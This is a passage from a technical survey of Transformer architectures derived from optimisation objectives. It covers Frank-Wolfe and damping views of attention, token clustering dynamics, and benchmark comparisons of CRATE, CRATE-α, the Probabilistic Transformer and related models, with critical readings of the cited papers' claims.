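Updating the words one at a time would restore descent but lose the parallel computation that makes Transformers fast. Another remedy, which keeps the updates parallel, is to move only part of the way at each step. Wu and Tu tried this with a Frank-Wolfe step with $\eta$ below 1, which averages the old and new probabilities, and with damping, which averages the scores $s_i + g_i$ instead.

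The second version averages the scores, which makes it a different algorithm. According to *Principled Parallel Mean-Field Inference for Discrete Random Fields*, it is a proximal gradient step that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old distributions in place of the squared distance. At $\tau = 1$, it converges whenever the weight on the new scores is below $1/(1+L)$, so equal weights on the old and new scores are safe if $L < 1$. In the two-variable example $L$ is 5, so this guarantee requires a weight below one sixth on the new scores.

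For the Frank-Wolfe version, the entropy's curvature determines how large the step can be. Wang shows that this curvature is at least $2\tau$ in every direction that keeps the probabilities summing to one. With $\sigma = 2$ and $L = 5$, the condition allows steps up to $4/7$, or about 0.57. This limit is exact for this example, because with larger steps the variables can keep oscillating.

A step size of 0.5 stops the swapping, but the result is not very useful. From the mirror-image start, both variables move to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is a stationary point but not a minimum. If the second variable starts at $(0.03, 0.97)$ instead, the symmetry breaks and the variables come to agree on label 1, but slowly. After five rounds, the most that Wu and Tu used, both probabilities of label 1 are between 0.52 and 0.53, and after ten they are about 0.8.

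Both versions look like residual connections because the new value is the old one plus a correction. Wu and Tu find that if damping with equal weights is also applied to the parents' scores, the model is similar to RealFormer, a transformer variant that carries attention scores from one layer to the next. But a standard residual connection adds every layer's output at full weight and never discounts it, while an average gives the old vector a weight below one, as the derived version of CRATE's attention step does. With equal weights, the contribution of each earlier round halves with every new round.

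Wu and Tu found no significant improvement from either version. Lê-Huu and Alahari got a similar result when they let training choose the step size and the entropy weight. One possible reason is that smaller steps mainly help an algorithm reach a fixed point. *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (2024) notes that damping doesn't change the fixed points. A network that stops after at most five rounds may never get near one, and its weights have been trained for the steps it takes.

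## A second Frank-Wolfe reading: tokens moving inside their convex hull

Softmax attention has a second link to the Frank-Wolfe method, one that needs no hidden labels or parents. Alcalde, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet describe it in *Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe* (ICML 2026). The method moves the token vectors themselves within their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. For points in a plane, the hull is a polygon whose corners are some of the points.

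### The hard-attention step

The model is a Transformer with one head, no feed-forward block and no mask. Let $B = Q^\top K$ be the query-key matrix, $V$ a square value matrix and $\beta$ the inverse temperature, which multiplies all the attention scores. The attention weights are $a_{ij} \propto e^{\beta x_i^\top Bx_j}$, and a layer adds $V\sum_j a_{ij}x_j$ to each token $x_i$.

Repeating this can make the tokens grow without limit. Layer normalisation would prevent that, but it is hard to analyse, so Alcalde and colleagues multiply every token by $(I+V)^{-1}$ instead. They also take $V = hI$, a positive multiple of the identity. The layer then becomes an average:

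$$x_i \leftarrow (1-\gamma)x_i + \gamma\sum_j a_{ij}x_j, \qquad \gamma = \frac{h}{1+h}.$$

As $\beta$ grows, the softmax turns into a hard maximum, and each token moves towards the one token with which it has the highest score:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \gamma(v - x_i), \qquad v = \arg\max_{y\in\mathcal C} y^\top Bx_i,$$

where $\mathcal C$ is the hull. Searching the whole hull gives the same answer as searching the tokens, because a linear function is always highest at a corner, and the corners are tokens. If $B$ is symmetric, $-Bx_i$ is the gradient at $x_i$ of

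$$J(x) = -\tfrac12 x^\top Bx,$$

so $v$ is the point of the hull where the linear approximation of $J$ is lowest. The update is therefore a Frank-Wolfe step on $J$ with step size $\gamma$.

This has little in common with the Frank-Wolfe steps of the Probabilistic Transformer beyond the algorithm.

| | Probabilistic Transformer | Hard attention |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | Label probabilities | Token vectors |
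| Set | A product of simplices, the same in every round | The hull of the current tokens |
| Objective | One CRF energy for the whole sentence | The same quadratic $J$ for each token separately |
| How tokens affect each other | Through the energy | Through the set |
| Step size | 1 | $h/(1+h)$ |

The hull cannot grow from layer to layer, since every new token is a weighted average of two points inside it. This depends on the choice of $V$, because a value matrix with unequal diagonal entries can give each coordinate a different step size. For example, if the tokens are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the second moves towards the third with a step of 0.6 in the first coordinate and 0.7 in the second, it lands at $(0.4, 0.7)$, outside the triangle.

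### Positive definite scores: tokens move to fixed corners

If $B$ is positive definite, $J$ is concave. A concave function never lies above its tangents, so the step lowers $J$ for every token at any step size between 0 and 1. The full steps of the Probabilistic Transformer have no such guarantee.

For example, suppose $B$ is the identity, the step size is ½, and the tokens are at $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.2, 0.1)$. The last token has scores of 0.2, −0.2 and 0.1 with the corners and 0.05 with itself, so it moves towards $(1,0)$.

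| Layer | Token | $J$ |
|---|---|---|
| start | (0.2, 0.1) | −0.025 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.05) | −0.181 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.025) | −0.320 |
| limit | (1, 0) | −0.5 |

The corners stay where they are, because each scores highest with itself. Alcalde and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. They divide the hull into one cell per corner, each containing the points that score highest with that corner. Each cell is convex, so a token that moves towards its corner stays in the same cell and moves towards the same corner in the next layer. It travels in a straight line, and each layer multiplies the remaining distance by $1-\gamma$. When all the corners have the same length, as measured by $x^\top Bx$, each cell contains the points nearest to its corner, and hard attention works like assigning points to the nearest cluster centre.

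The theorem states that the tokens approach their corners at least exponentially fast for any sequence of step sizes between 0 and 1, which is too strong. With step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, a token gets at most halfway to its corner, however many layers there are. A constant step size is enough for the exponential rate.

The theorem also requires every corner to score higher with itself than with any other corner. A fifth token at $(0.3, 0.75)$ would be a corner of the enlarged hull but fail this condition, because it scores 0.65 with itself and 0.75 with $(0,1)$. It would move, and the hull would shrink. Alcalde and colleagues show that independent Gaussian corners almost always meet the condition in high dimensions. With 768 dimensions and $B = I$, such a corner scores around 768 with itself and typically within about 28 of zero with the others. However, tokens in a trained model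 are not independent draws.

### Negative semidefinite scores: collapse towards the origin

Reversing the sign of $B$ makes $J$ convex, with a minimum of zero at the origin, and each token moves towards the token least aligned with it. In the example, a step of ½ takes $(0.2, 0.1)$ towards $(-1,0)$, to $(-0.4, 0.05)$. This step goes past the minimum, so the token's objective rises from 0.025 to 0.081. In the same layer, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ move towards each other and meet at the origin.

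Alcalde and colleagues use shrinking steps, $\gamma = 2/(t+2)$ in layer $t$, counting from zero. They let $-B$ change between layers as long as it never increases in any direction, and obtain the bound

$$J(x_i) \le \frac{2\lambda D^2}{t+1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $-B$ in the first layer and $D$ the diameter of the starting hull. They call this a linear rate, but a linear rate in the usual sense is much faster than $1/t$. The schedule is also an odd one for a Transformer. It requires $h = 2/t$, so the value matrix would have to be infinite in the first layer and fade with depth.

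The proof uses the origin as a candidate point in every layer, so the hull must keep containing it. The September 2025 version of the paper requires this only at the start, which isn't enough. Two tokens on a line at −1 and 3, with $B = -1$, swap places in the first layer of this schedule and move to 5/3 and 1/3 in the next. The origin is now outside the hull, and both tokens end up at 1/3, where $J$ is positive. The origin stays in the hull if every token $x$ has a partner at $-x$, because the update preserves these pairs (barring ties) and the origin is halfway between partners. Even then, a small $J$ means the tokens are close to the origin only if $-B$ stays clearly positive definite. If $B$ maps a direction to zero, the tokens can remain spread out along it.

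### Soft attention: long-lived clusters, then collapse

At finite $\beta$, the corners no longer stay fixed. Alcalde and colleagues state that with $B = I$ and a small enough step size, all tokens converge to a single point. In the abstract they give this point as the origin, but in the proposition they state only that it lies somewhere in the initial hull.

Two tokens at $r$ and $-r$ on a line show how slow the collapse can be. With a step size of ½, each layer of ordinary soft attention multiplies $r$ by $1 - 1/(1+e^{2\beta r^2})$. The table starts from $r = 1$.

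| $\beta$ | Initial weight on the other token | Layers until the distance has halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.25% | about 44 |
| 5 | 0.005% | about 1,250 |
| 10 | 0.0000002% | about 13 million |

At $\beta = 5$ the two clusters eventually merge, but this would take more layers than any Transformer in use has. Their objective $J = -\tfrac12 r^2$ rises in every layer, so soft attention slowly undoes what the hard-attention step achieves. This happens because the corners are tokens too. If $1$ and $-1$ were held fixed and a third token attended only to them, it would settle at 0.9999. But each corner gives a little weight to the other and moves slightly inwards, which shrinks the hull.

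*A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) anticipated such metastability, in which a system stays near one state for a very long time before moving to its final one. Its bounds on the speed of convergence to one cluster shrink like $e^{-\beta}$. Alcalde and colleagues add an explicit description of the long-lived state, which is the arrangement hard attention would reach.

They prove their theorem about lifetimes for a randomised model, because they found it difficult to compare soft and hard attention directly. Each token picks one token at random, with the attention weights as probabilities, and moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards it. On average this equals the soft-attention step, but a single token stays with its cluster until a rare jump instead of drifting a little in every layer. For large enough $\beta$, tokens that start well inside a cell will, with high probability,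 get close to its corner in a number of layers that doesn't depend on $\beta$, then stay nearby for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta$. The growth rate depends on the gap between a corner's score with itself and its scores with other corners, minus a correction for the spread of the clusters.

The conditions on the corners are strict. The corners must all have the same length, each must score higher with itself than with the others by a fixed margin, and the hull must have an acute angle at every corner. The example triangle doesn't meet the angle condition because its angle at $(0,1)$ is a right angle. In the plane, no polygon with more than three corners can meet it, since at least one of its angles is 90 degrees or more.

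A large $\beta$ is plausible. *Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (2025) notes that large weight matrices can make the softmax of a real Transformer behave like a hard maximum. High dimension can have a similar effect. In a simplified normalised model, *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) finds that attention between clusters falls exponentially as the dimension grows, provided that each token's similarity to its own cluster exceeds its similarity to any other by a fixed amount.

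### Which assumptions trained models break

Alcalde and colleagues illustrate their results with two-dimensional simulations and don't test trained models. Other measurements show how far the assumptions are from practice.

Symmetry of $B$ is a reasonable approximation for some models. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, compared the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of $Q^\top K$ in many pretrained models. They found much more symmetry in encoder-only models such as BERT, which see the whole text at once, than in text generators such as GPT, LLaMA 3 and Mistral. They trace the difference to the training objective. When a model predicts missing words from both sides, each pair of tokens contributes a nearly symmetric update to the matrix, whereas next-word prediction uses the two tokens in different roles. The hard-attention model has no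 mask, so it resembles an encoder in any case. (Whether layers with asymmetric scores can have an energy at all is a separate question.)

In a standard head, $Q^\top K$ cannot be positive definite, because $Q$ and $K$ have only $p < d$ rows and so its rank is at most $p$. If $B$ is positive semidefinite, we can still write $B = R^\top R$ and apply the theorem to the projected tokens $Rx_i$. CRATE's heads have this form, with $R = U_k^\top$.

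The signs are a harder problem, because the result about fixed corners requires both $B$ and $V$ to be positive. In *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, Trockman and Kolter (2023) found that the query-key product in pretrained image Transformers often has a positive diagonal, while the product of the value and output matrices tends to have a negative one. An $h$ between −1 and 0 makes $\gamma$ negative, so tokens would move away from the token they attend to. In language models the pattern was less clear, often with both signs reversed, which is closer to collapse towards the origin. Neither pattern matches the case with fixed corners. The negative sign also seems to help training. When they initialised a small image model to imitate the pretrained pattern, it reached 91.4% on CIFAR-10, and flipping the sign of the value-output product lowered that to 89.7%.

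The substitute for layer normalisation also changes the geometry. It divides all tokens by the same number, whereas real layer normalisation places them on a sphere, or on an ellipsoid if the learned gains differ. Every token on such a surface is a corner of the hull, so none would lie inside. High dimension has a similar effect, because 197 tokens in 768 dimensions are all corners unless they are specially arranged. If each token also scores highest with itself, hard attention moves none of them. Alcalde and colleagues suggest that the number of corners often stays in the tens even for thousands of tokens, and cite studies in which attention concentrates on a small share of the tokens. But those studies count the tokens that receive attention, and a token can be a corner without receiving any from the others.

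Several results show that the final collapse depends on the special value matrix. Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, studies normalised tokens under the causal mask that text generators use. With the identity as value matrix, all tokens merge, whatever the queries and keys. Yi instead uses a diagonal value matrix with entries 8 and 3. The first token settles at $(1,0)$, and the second can settle at $(-0.8, 0.6)$. There, the second token's attention weights are one third on the first token and two thirds on itself. Its attention output is $(-1.6, 1.2)$, twice its own vector, so normalisation returns it to the same place. This arrangement is stable, and 38% of 20,000 random starts ended in it or one of its mirror images. With three tokens, Yi constructs a stable arrangement in which every pair is at least 90 degrees apart. These clusters never merge, so they are not metastable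 in the sense of Alcalde and colleagues.

Random weights and changing attention patterns also affect where tokens end up. In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026), Fedorov, Sander and colleagues replace fixed weights with the random weights a Transformer has before training, and prove that two tokens can then end up on opposite sides of the sphere. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) argues that tokens can get stuck at interior points if the attention pattern changes quickly enough across layers.

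Clustering occurs in some trained networks, but not all. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) finds clusters of tokens with similar directions in the later layers of a 24-layer language model that includes layer normalisation and feed-forward blocks. However, that model's weights were constrained to fit the theory. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, report that tokens do not inevitably grow more similar, even in existing pretrained models, and that whether they do depends on the eigenvalues of the value and output weights. The missing feed-forward block may matter most near the end of the network. According to *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026), a trained feed-forward block can move tokens out of a long-lived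 cluster state in the final layers, in a direction that lowers the training loss.

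## How well the derived architectures perform

Researchers have trained most of the derived architectures alongside standard Transformers. The results depend heavily on whether a comparison holds parameter count, computation or training data equal.

### CRATE in 2023

Yu and colleagues trained CRATE on ImageNet in four sizes. Accuracy rose from 66.7% for the smallest model, with 6.1 million parameters, to 71.3% for the largest, with 77.6 million. A standard vision Transformer (ViT) reached 71.5% with only 5.7 million parameters. CRATE-Large has more than three times as many parameters as CRATE-Base, but its accuracy was only half a percentage point higher.

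CRATE-Base has about as many parameters as ViT-Small, and similar pairs exist for other tasks. The table compares these pairs, with parameter counts in brackets.

| Task | CRATE | Standard Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained with labels (accuracy) | 70.8% (22.8M) | 72.4% (22.1M) |
| ImageNet, linear classifier on features learned without labels (accuracy) | 67.4% (22.8M) | 75.6% (22.1M) |
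| Flower species, after learning to fill in hidden image patches (accuracy) | 78.5% (44.6M) | 84.2% (47.6M) |
| Next-word prediction on web text (loss, lower is better) | 3.37 (60M) | 3.04 (64M) |

The gap between the two models is only 1.6 points when they are trained with labels, but about eight points without them. The larger gap is awkward for an architecture whose objective is supposed to measure representation quality independently of any task.

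CRATE, too, performs less well on language. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, a CRATE version of BERT with 61 million parameters averaged 74.4, while a standard BERT with 41 million averaged 77.5. One test, WNLI, narrows the gap. CRATE scored 56.3 on it, which is what a model gets by always giving the more common answer, while the standard BERT scored 30.1. Without WNLI, CRATE averages 76.7 and the standard BERT 83.4.

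CRATE also does more computation than a ViT with the same number of parameters. Its ISTA step multiplies by the same dictionary $D$ twice, and its tokens are twice as wide as those of ViT-Small. Calculated from the formulas for the two layers, CRATE-Base needs almost 40% more multiplications per image than ViT-Small.

### CRATE-α: a wider and looser sparse coding block

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, suspected that the ISTA block was holding CRATE back, since it has only an eighth as many weights as a standard feed-forward block. They rebuilt it in three steps and called the result CRATE-α. The new block uses a dictionary $D$ with $d$ rows and $4d$ columns, and takes two ISTA steps from zero to find a sparse code $A$ for the tokens $X'$ that leave the attention block:

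$$A_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\eta D^\top X' - \eta\lambda\mathbf 1\big), \qquad A = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(A_1 + \eta D^\top(X' - DA_1) - \eta\lambda\mathbf 1\big).$$

The tests of each change used Base models with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The models were trained first on ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million photographs, and then on ImageNet-1K.

| Version | Output of the second block | Main weights per layer | ImageNet accuracy |
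|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | One ISTA step with a square $D$ | $3d^2$ | 68.5% |
| Wider dictionary | $DA$ | $6d^2$ | 73.8% |
| Separate output dictionary $\hat D$ | $\hat DA$ | $10d^2$ | 75.8% |
| Skip connection | $X' + \hat DA$ | $10d^2$ | 76.5% |

Each change gives up part of the derivation. CRATE's argument for ignoring $R(X)$ in this block assumes a dictionary with orthogonal columns, which is impossible for a matrix with four times as many columns as rows. The wider block also returns $DA$ instead of the code, so the tokens themselves no longer need to be sparse, although the objective rewards sparse tokens. With a separate $\hat D$, the output isn't a reconstruction of $X'$ either, and the objective doesn't specify what it should be. The skip connection makes sense only because the output doesn't have to reconstruct $X'$. With the original dictionary, $DA$ would approximate $X'$, and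 adding the two would roughly double every token.

The finished block differs in form from an ordinary feed-forward block with a fixed bias only in its second ISTA step. If it stopped at $A_1$, its output would be $X' + \hat D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\eta D^\top X' - \eta\lambda\mathbf 1)$. Yang and colleagues say that the changes preserve CRATE's mathematical interpretability. That is fair for the code $A$, which still comes from a stated sparse coding problem, but not for how the block then updates the tokens.

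The table also can't show how much of the gain came from loosening the derivation, because the first two changes more than tripled the number of parameters. Only the skip connection's 0.7-point gain came without extra parameters.

CRATE-α scales better than CRATE. With patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the Base model reached 83.2% and the Large model 85.1%, compared with 79.5% for the best earlier CRATE. With 16-pixel patches, the Large model reached 84.6%, compared with 85.2% for the corresponding ViT at a similar amount of computation. The gap between the Base CRATE-α and ViT with 16-pixel patches was wider, at 81.2% and 84.0%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the gap narrows with size. But their Large CRATE-α used images 336 pixels wide instead of 224, which probably helped.

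They also describe CRATE-α as matching ViT's efficiency, but their own measurements don't support this. At Base size, CRATE-α has 16% fewer parameters than ViT but needs 47% more operations per image, and it processes 233 images per second compared with ViT's 375. The extra operations again come from reusing weights. Computing $A$ takes three multiplications by $D$, so each layer uses its $10d^2$ weights to do about $18d^2$ multiplications per token. A standard layer has $12d^2$ weights and does $12d^2$ multiplications per token, apart from the attention scores.

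The largest version, CRATE-α-Huge, has 527 million parameters. After training on captioned images, it classified 72.3% of ImageNet images correctly without training on ImageNet's labels, 2.5 points more than the Large version. A standard ViT of the same configuration did better, but it was trained somewhat differently.

The improvement was smaller on text. A CRATE-α model with 120 million parameters reached a loss of 3.14 on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, compared with 2.85 for a GPT-2 with 124 million. Yang and colleagues stopped the run at 55% of the steps used to train the original CRATE, so more training would presumably have reduced the gap. But the smaller GPT-2 in the earlier comparison reached 3.04 with about half as many parameters as the CRATE-α model.

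### Other architectures based on compression

PRISM, which divides its heads into signal and noise heads, has a similar gap. Huang trained a 124-million-parameter version on about 18 billion tokens of OpenWebText and got a loss of about 3.10. Its perplexity (the exponential of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between) was about 22, compared with 17 for GPT-2.

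Huang calls PRISM's 0.25 gap in loss marginal and points out that the settings came from a smaller experiment without further tuning. But the gap is larger than the gain from nearly doubling GPT-2's size in Yu and colleagues' comparison, where going from 64 to 124 million parameters lowered its loss by 0.19. Huang also reports that PRISM beat GPT-2 on simple children's stories, with a loss of about 1.55, and presents this as parameter efficiency, but PRISM had 50 million parameters in that test and GPT-2 had 22 million.

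Among the models without a feed-forward block, the ADMM design of Bai and colleagues comes closest to CRATE in accuracy. They trained both models without labels, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier to the features. The ADMM model reached 88.88% on CIFAR-10 and 63.54% on CIFAR-100, while CRATE reached 89.18% and 63.56%. The ADMM model has about 31% fewer parameters, roughly the reduction expected from removing the dictionary, which holds a third of the weights in a CRATE layer.

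This is a small test, since each image has only 16 patches. In a further experiment, Bai and colleagues replaced every feed-forward block of a standard ViT with a plain ReLU and trained the result to imitate the original. This removed about 66% of the parameters, and they describe the remaining accuracy as competitive. A standard ViT is not derived from sparse rate reduction or ADMM, so a model may be able to do without feed-forward blocks for reasons unrelated to the derivation.

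The Token Statistics Transformer trades accuracy for speed. Wen and colleagues found its attention 3.6 points less accurate than CRATE's on ImageNet.

### The Probabilistic Transformer on small datasets

The Probabilistic Transformer was tested against a standard Transformer in 2023 on datasets of roughly 10,000 to 60,000 training sentences. The two models were tuned separately for nearly every task, and their results were averaged over five runs. The best Probabilistic Transformer usually had between a fifth and a half as many parameters as the best standard model.

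| Task | Measure | Standard Transformer | Probabilistic Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked words, Penn Treebank | Perplexity (lower is better) | 58.43 | 62.86 |
| Masked words, BLLIP news text | Perplexity (lower is better) | 101.91 | 123.18 |
| Parts of speech, Penn Treebank | Accuracy | 96.44% | 96.29% |
| Names of people, places and organisations | F1 score | 74.02 | 75.47 |
| Film reviews, two classes | Accuracy | 82.51% | 82.04% |
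| Film reviews, five classes | Accuracy | 40.13% | 42.77% |
| New combinations of familiar words (COGS) | Whole sentences correct | 82.05% | 84.60% |

The Probabilistic Transformer did better than a standard transformer at finding names and at classifying reviews into finer categories. It also scored higher on COGS, but by only slightly more than the variation between runs. It was clearly worse at predicting masked words, the task closest to how language models are trained, with perplexity 8% higher on one dataset and 21% higher on the other.

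The Probabilistic Transformer fell further behind on datasets with more than 100,000 sentences. Its paper suggests that the missing feed-forward block might be one cause. Despite being smaller, the model was also about three times slower than a standard Transformer at masked-word prediction, because it uses separate score matrices for different distances between words.

### Scaling up with shared weights

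Kuang and colleagues returned to masked-word prediction in 2026 with models of up to 0.4 billion parameters. They first had to solve a tuning problem. The current Probabilistic Transformer, which includes the topic block, has six scaling factors for its messages in addition to the learning rate. The best value of each depends on the others and changes as the model grows, so repeating the search at every size would take too much compute.

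Kuang and colleagues adapted maximal update parametrisation, which adjusts initial weights and learning rates to the width of a network so that settings found on a small model keep working on a large one. The usual version rescales the numbers inside the network, but here those numbers are probabilities that must add up to one, so the researchers changed the CRF's factors and the entropy weight instead. This has the same effect as multiplying the label probabilities by the number of labels $d$ when computing scores and messages, and dividing the attention scores by the head dimension $p$. The change corrects for averaged scores shrinking as labels are added.

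They then tuned only the smallest model, with 17 million parameters. To check the transfer, they tried 62 random changes of up to 20% in all seven settings of a model with 1,536 labels. None lowered the loss by more than 0.4%.

Every model trained for one pass over MiniPile, a text collection of about six gigabytes. The Probabilistic Transformer had a lower loss than BERT at every parameter count, even though Kuang and colleagues tuned BERT separately at each size. It had a higher loss than the Universal Transformer, which applies one standard layer repeatedly.

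BERT has different weights in each layer, so a token passes through each weight matrix once. The Probabilistic Transformer shares its weights and applies the same matrices in every round, so its win over BERT doesn't mean that it makes better use of computation. For example, the layers of a standard Transformer with 12 layers and tokens of width 768 have about 85 million weights and use about 85 million multiplications per token, apart from the attention scores. A model with all 85 million weights in one shared standard layer would be about 2,660 wide. If it runs that layer 12 times, it uses about a billion multiplications per token, 12 times as many.

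The number of parameters therefore measures how much memory the weights take up, but not how long the model takes to run or train. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation accounts for part of the advantage over BERT. The Universal Transformer is a fairer comparison because it also shares weights across layers, but it doesn't tie the matrices within its layer to the factors of a CRF as the Probabilistic Transformer does. The Universal Transformer's lower loss suggests that sharing across layers is useful and that the additional ties reduce accuracy.

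Training the Probabilistic Transformer is also slow because it can't use FlashAttention, a widely used technique that computes attention in blocks without storing the full table of weights.

### Forecasting and generating time series

Xiong and colleagues' ST-PT extends the Probabilistic Transformer to data with several parallel series, such as the temperature, humidity and pressure from a weather station. It cuts each series into short segments. A segment can depend on other segments of the same series or on segments of other series from the same time, and a single softmax divides the weight between the two kinds of dependency.

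Xiong and colleagues compared ST-PT with five strong forecasting models from around 2023 on seven standard datasets. ST-PT ranked fourth of six by mean squared error on every dataset. PatchTST, a Transformer that also works on segments, had a lower error on all seven, and ST-PT's error was between 6% and 14% higher than PatchTST's on six of them. Xiong and colleagues' description of ST-PT as within a few percent of the strong baselines is therefore generous.

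Xiong and colleagues then tested whether editing the factor graph helps, starting with artificial data whose structure they knew.

| Added knowledge | Error with 150 examples, without and with it | Error with 15,000 examples, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| One series follows another after a known delay | 0.261, 0.219 | 0.0026, 0.0023 |
| Known period | 0.230, 0.222 | 0.194, 0.195 |
| Smooth trend | 0.611, 0.497 | 0.064, 0.061 |

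The additions helped most when examples were scarce, and the trend factor helped more as the data got noisier. Specifying which series were unrelated had almost no effect, probably because the model had already learned to ignore them.

The benefit mostly disappeared on real data. With 5% of the training data, the trend factor reduced the error on three of five datasets, by 1% to 3%, and increased it on the other two. With all the data, it increased the error on four of the five. On one dataset of electricity transformer temperatures, the error rose from 0.286 to 0.305. Xiong and colleagues conclude that no single addition of this kind improves the state of the art on established benchmarks.

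ST-PT did better at generating series that match a description. In this version the description determines the CRF's factor matrices, so each description gets its own network. Across ten datasets and six measures, it had the best average rank of 11 methods (2.78, with the runner-up at 3.85) and came first in 24 of 60 comparisons. The other methods are quite different models, so we can't tell from the ranking whether the CRF helped or whether generating the weights from the description would work as well in an ordinary Transformer.

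A third version forecasts one segment at a time. It beat LSTNet, an older recurrent network, in all 12 tests, with errors 3% to 15% lower. Xiong and colleagues say it is slower and less accurate than models that predict the whole forecast period at once.

### Whether looser derivations perform better

Departing from the derivation has usually raised accuracy. Learning the output matrix during training raised CRATE's ImageNet accuracy by 7.5 points, and loosening the sparse coding block in CRATE-α added another eight. Most of these changes also added parameters, so the size of the gains is weak evidence of how much the theory itself limits accuracy.

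In most comparisons that hold the number of parameters fixed, the model that follows the derivation less closely performs better. The skip connection in CRATE-α helped without adding weights, the Universal Transformer beat the Probabilistic Transformer, and CRATE variants did better on CIFAR with output matrices that the objective doesn't justify. But not every constraint hurts performance. Sharing weights across rounds, which the CRF requires, lets a small model perform better for its parameter count, and the ADMM model keeps the derived shrinkage with almost no loss in performance.

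Constraints may also help more when data are scarce. A derivation restricts which functions a network can learn, much as the added factors in ST-PT do. Those factors helped with 150 examples but hardly at all with 15,000. The Probabilistic Transformer's results fit this pattern, since it was competitive on small datasets but fell behind on large ones. The evidence is thin, because only the ST-PT experiments varied the amount of data while holding the model and the task fixed.

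All of these models are small by current standards. CRATE-α-Huge has about 0.5 billion parameters, whereas standard vision Transformers had reached 22 billion by 2023. The largest Probabilistic Transformer has 0.4 billion and predicts masked words instead of generating text. Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more and train on trillions of tokens, hundreds of times as many as PRISM trained on.

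The amount of data matters for interpreting the MiniPile result in particular. At about four characters per token, six gigabytes is some 1.5 billion tokens, fewer than four for each parameter of the largest model. With so little text, a model that does more computation with each parameter can have an advantage over BERT that it would lose if BERT had more data.

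## How far the derivations reach standard Transformers

CRATE and the Probabilistic Transformer both differ from a standard Transformer, so their derivations don't apply to standard models directly. A common argument by analogy is that because an objective yields a layer much like a Transformer's, Transformers probably optimise something like that objective. This argument needs three more premises. Some objective must yield the standard layer itself, with its separately learned matrices. All the layers must share that objective, or the stack as a whole isn't minimising a single objective. The trained weights must also make the objective fall on real inputs.

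### Which updates are gradient steps

A layer with a residual connection has the form $x \leftarrow x + F(x)$. It is a plain gradient step if $F = -\eta\nabla E$ for some energy $E$. The Jacobian of $F$, the matrix of derivatives $\partial F_a/\partial x_b$, is then $-\eta$ times the matrix of second derivatives of $E$, which is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Conversely, if $F$ is smooth everywhere and its Jacobian is always symmetric, an energy exists. We can therefore test for an energy without guessing one. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) applies this test to softmax attention.

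For a token with two coordinates, the rotation $F(x_1, x_2) = (-x_2, x_1)$ points at right angles to the token. It fails the test because the off-diagonal entries of its Jacobian are $-1$ and $1$, so the matrix is not symmetric. If $F$ were the downhill direction of some $E$, following it around a circle would lower $E$ all the way, which is impossible because $E$ must have its original value when the path returns to its starting point.

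A standard head can produce this rotation. If the input has only one token, its attention weight is 1 and the head adds $OVx$, where training can make $OV$ a quarter turn. A narrow head can also have an asymmetric Jacobian. With $p = 1$, the head projects the token onto one direction and adds the result along another, so the Jacobian is symmetric only if the two directions are parallel.

The queries and keys add a further condition. Let a token $x$ attend to fixed context tokens $x_j$ with weights $a_j$, and write $A = OV$ and $B = Q^\top K$. The Jacobian of the head's output is

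$$J = \frac{1}{\sqrt p}\,A\,C\,B^\top, \qquad C = \sum_j a_j(x_j - \bar x)(x_j - \bar x)^\top, \qquad \bar x = \sum_j a_jx_j.$$

(*Echo* (2026) gives an equivalent formula with the query as the variable.) $C$ is the covariance of the context under the attention weights. With two context tokens that differ by $u$, $C$ is proportional to $uu^\top$, so $J$ is proportional to $(Au)(Bu)^\top$. This is symmetric only if $Au$ and $Bu$ are parallel. For this to hold in every context, $A$ must be a multiple of $B$, except when $B$ has rank one. The Probabilistic Transformer ties its matrices in this way, whereas a standard Transformer learns $A$ and $B$ separately.

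When all tokens move at once, even tied and symmetric matrices fail the test. The effect of token $j$ on token $i$ scales with $a_{ij}$, and the reverse effect scales with $a_{ji}$. As in the Probabilistic Transformer, $a_{ij}$ and $a_{ji}$ can differ even when the scores are symmetric.

A looser notion of descent can accommodate this. If $A = B$ and both are symmetric, define

$$E = -\frac{\sqrt p}{2}\sum_{i,j}e^{s_{ij}}, \qquad -\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j e^{s_{ij}}Bx_j = R_i\sum_j a_{ij}Bx_j,$$

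where $R_i = \sum_l e^{s_{il}}$ is the normalising sum. The head's output is thus the downhill direction divided by $R_i$, which amounts to a separate step size for each token. This is a preconditioned gradient step, $x \leftarrow x - \eta P\nabla E$ with a positive definite matrix $P$. It still points downhill, so small enough steps lower $E$. *Spectral Selection in Symmetric Self-Attention Dynamics* (2026) describes the same fact as a gradient flow under a measure of distance that depends on the tokens.

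An update can also lower an energy even if it wasn't designed as a preconditioned gradient step on that energy. One example is $F(x) = -x + 3x^\perp$, where $x^\perp$ is $x$ rotated by a quarter turn. Its Jacobian is not symmetric, but $x + \eta F(x)$ is shorter than $x$ for every step size $\eta$ below 0.2, so the update lowers $\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2$. Asymmetry therefore rules out a plain gradient step but not descent. Showing that an asymmetric layer performs descent requires naming the energy and checking that the layer lowers it.

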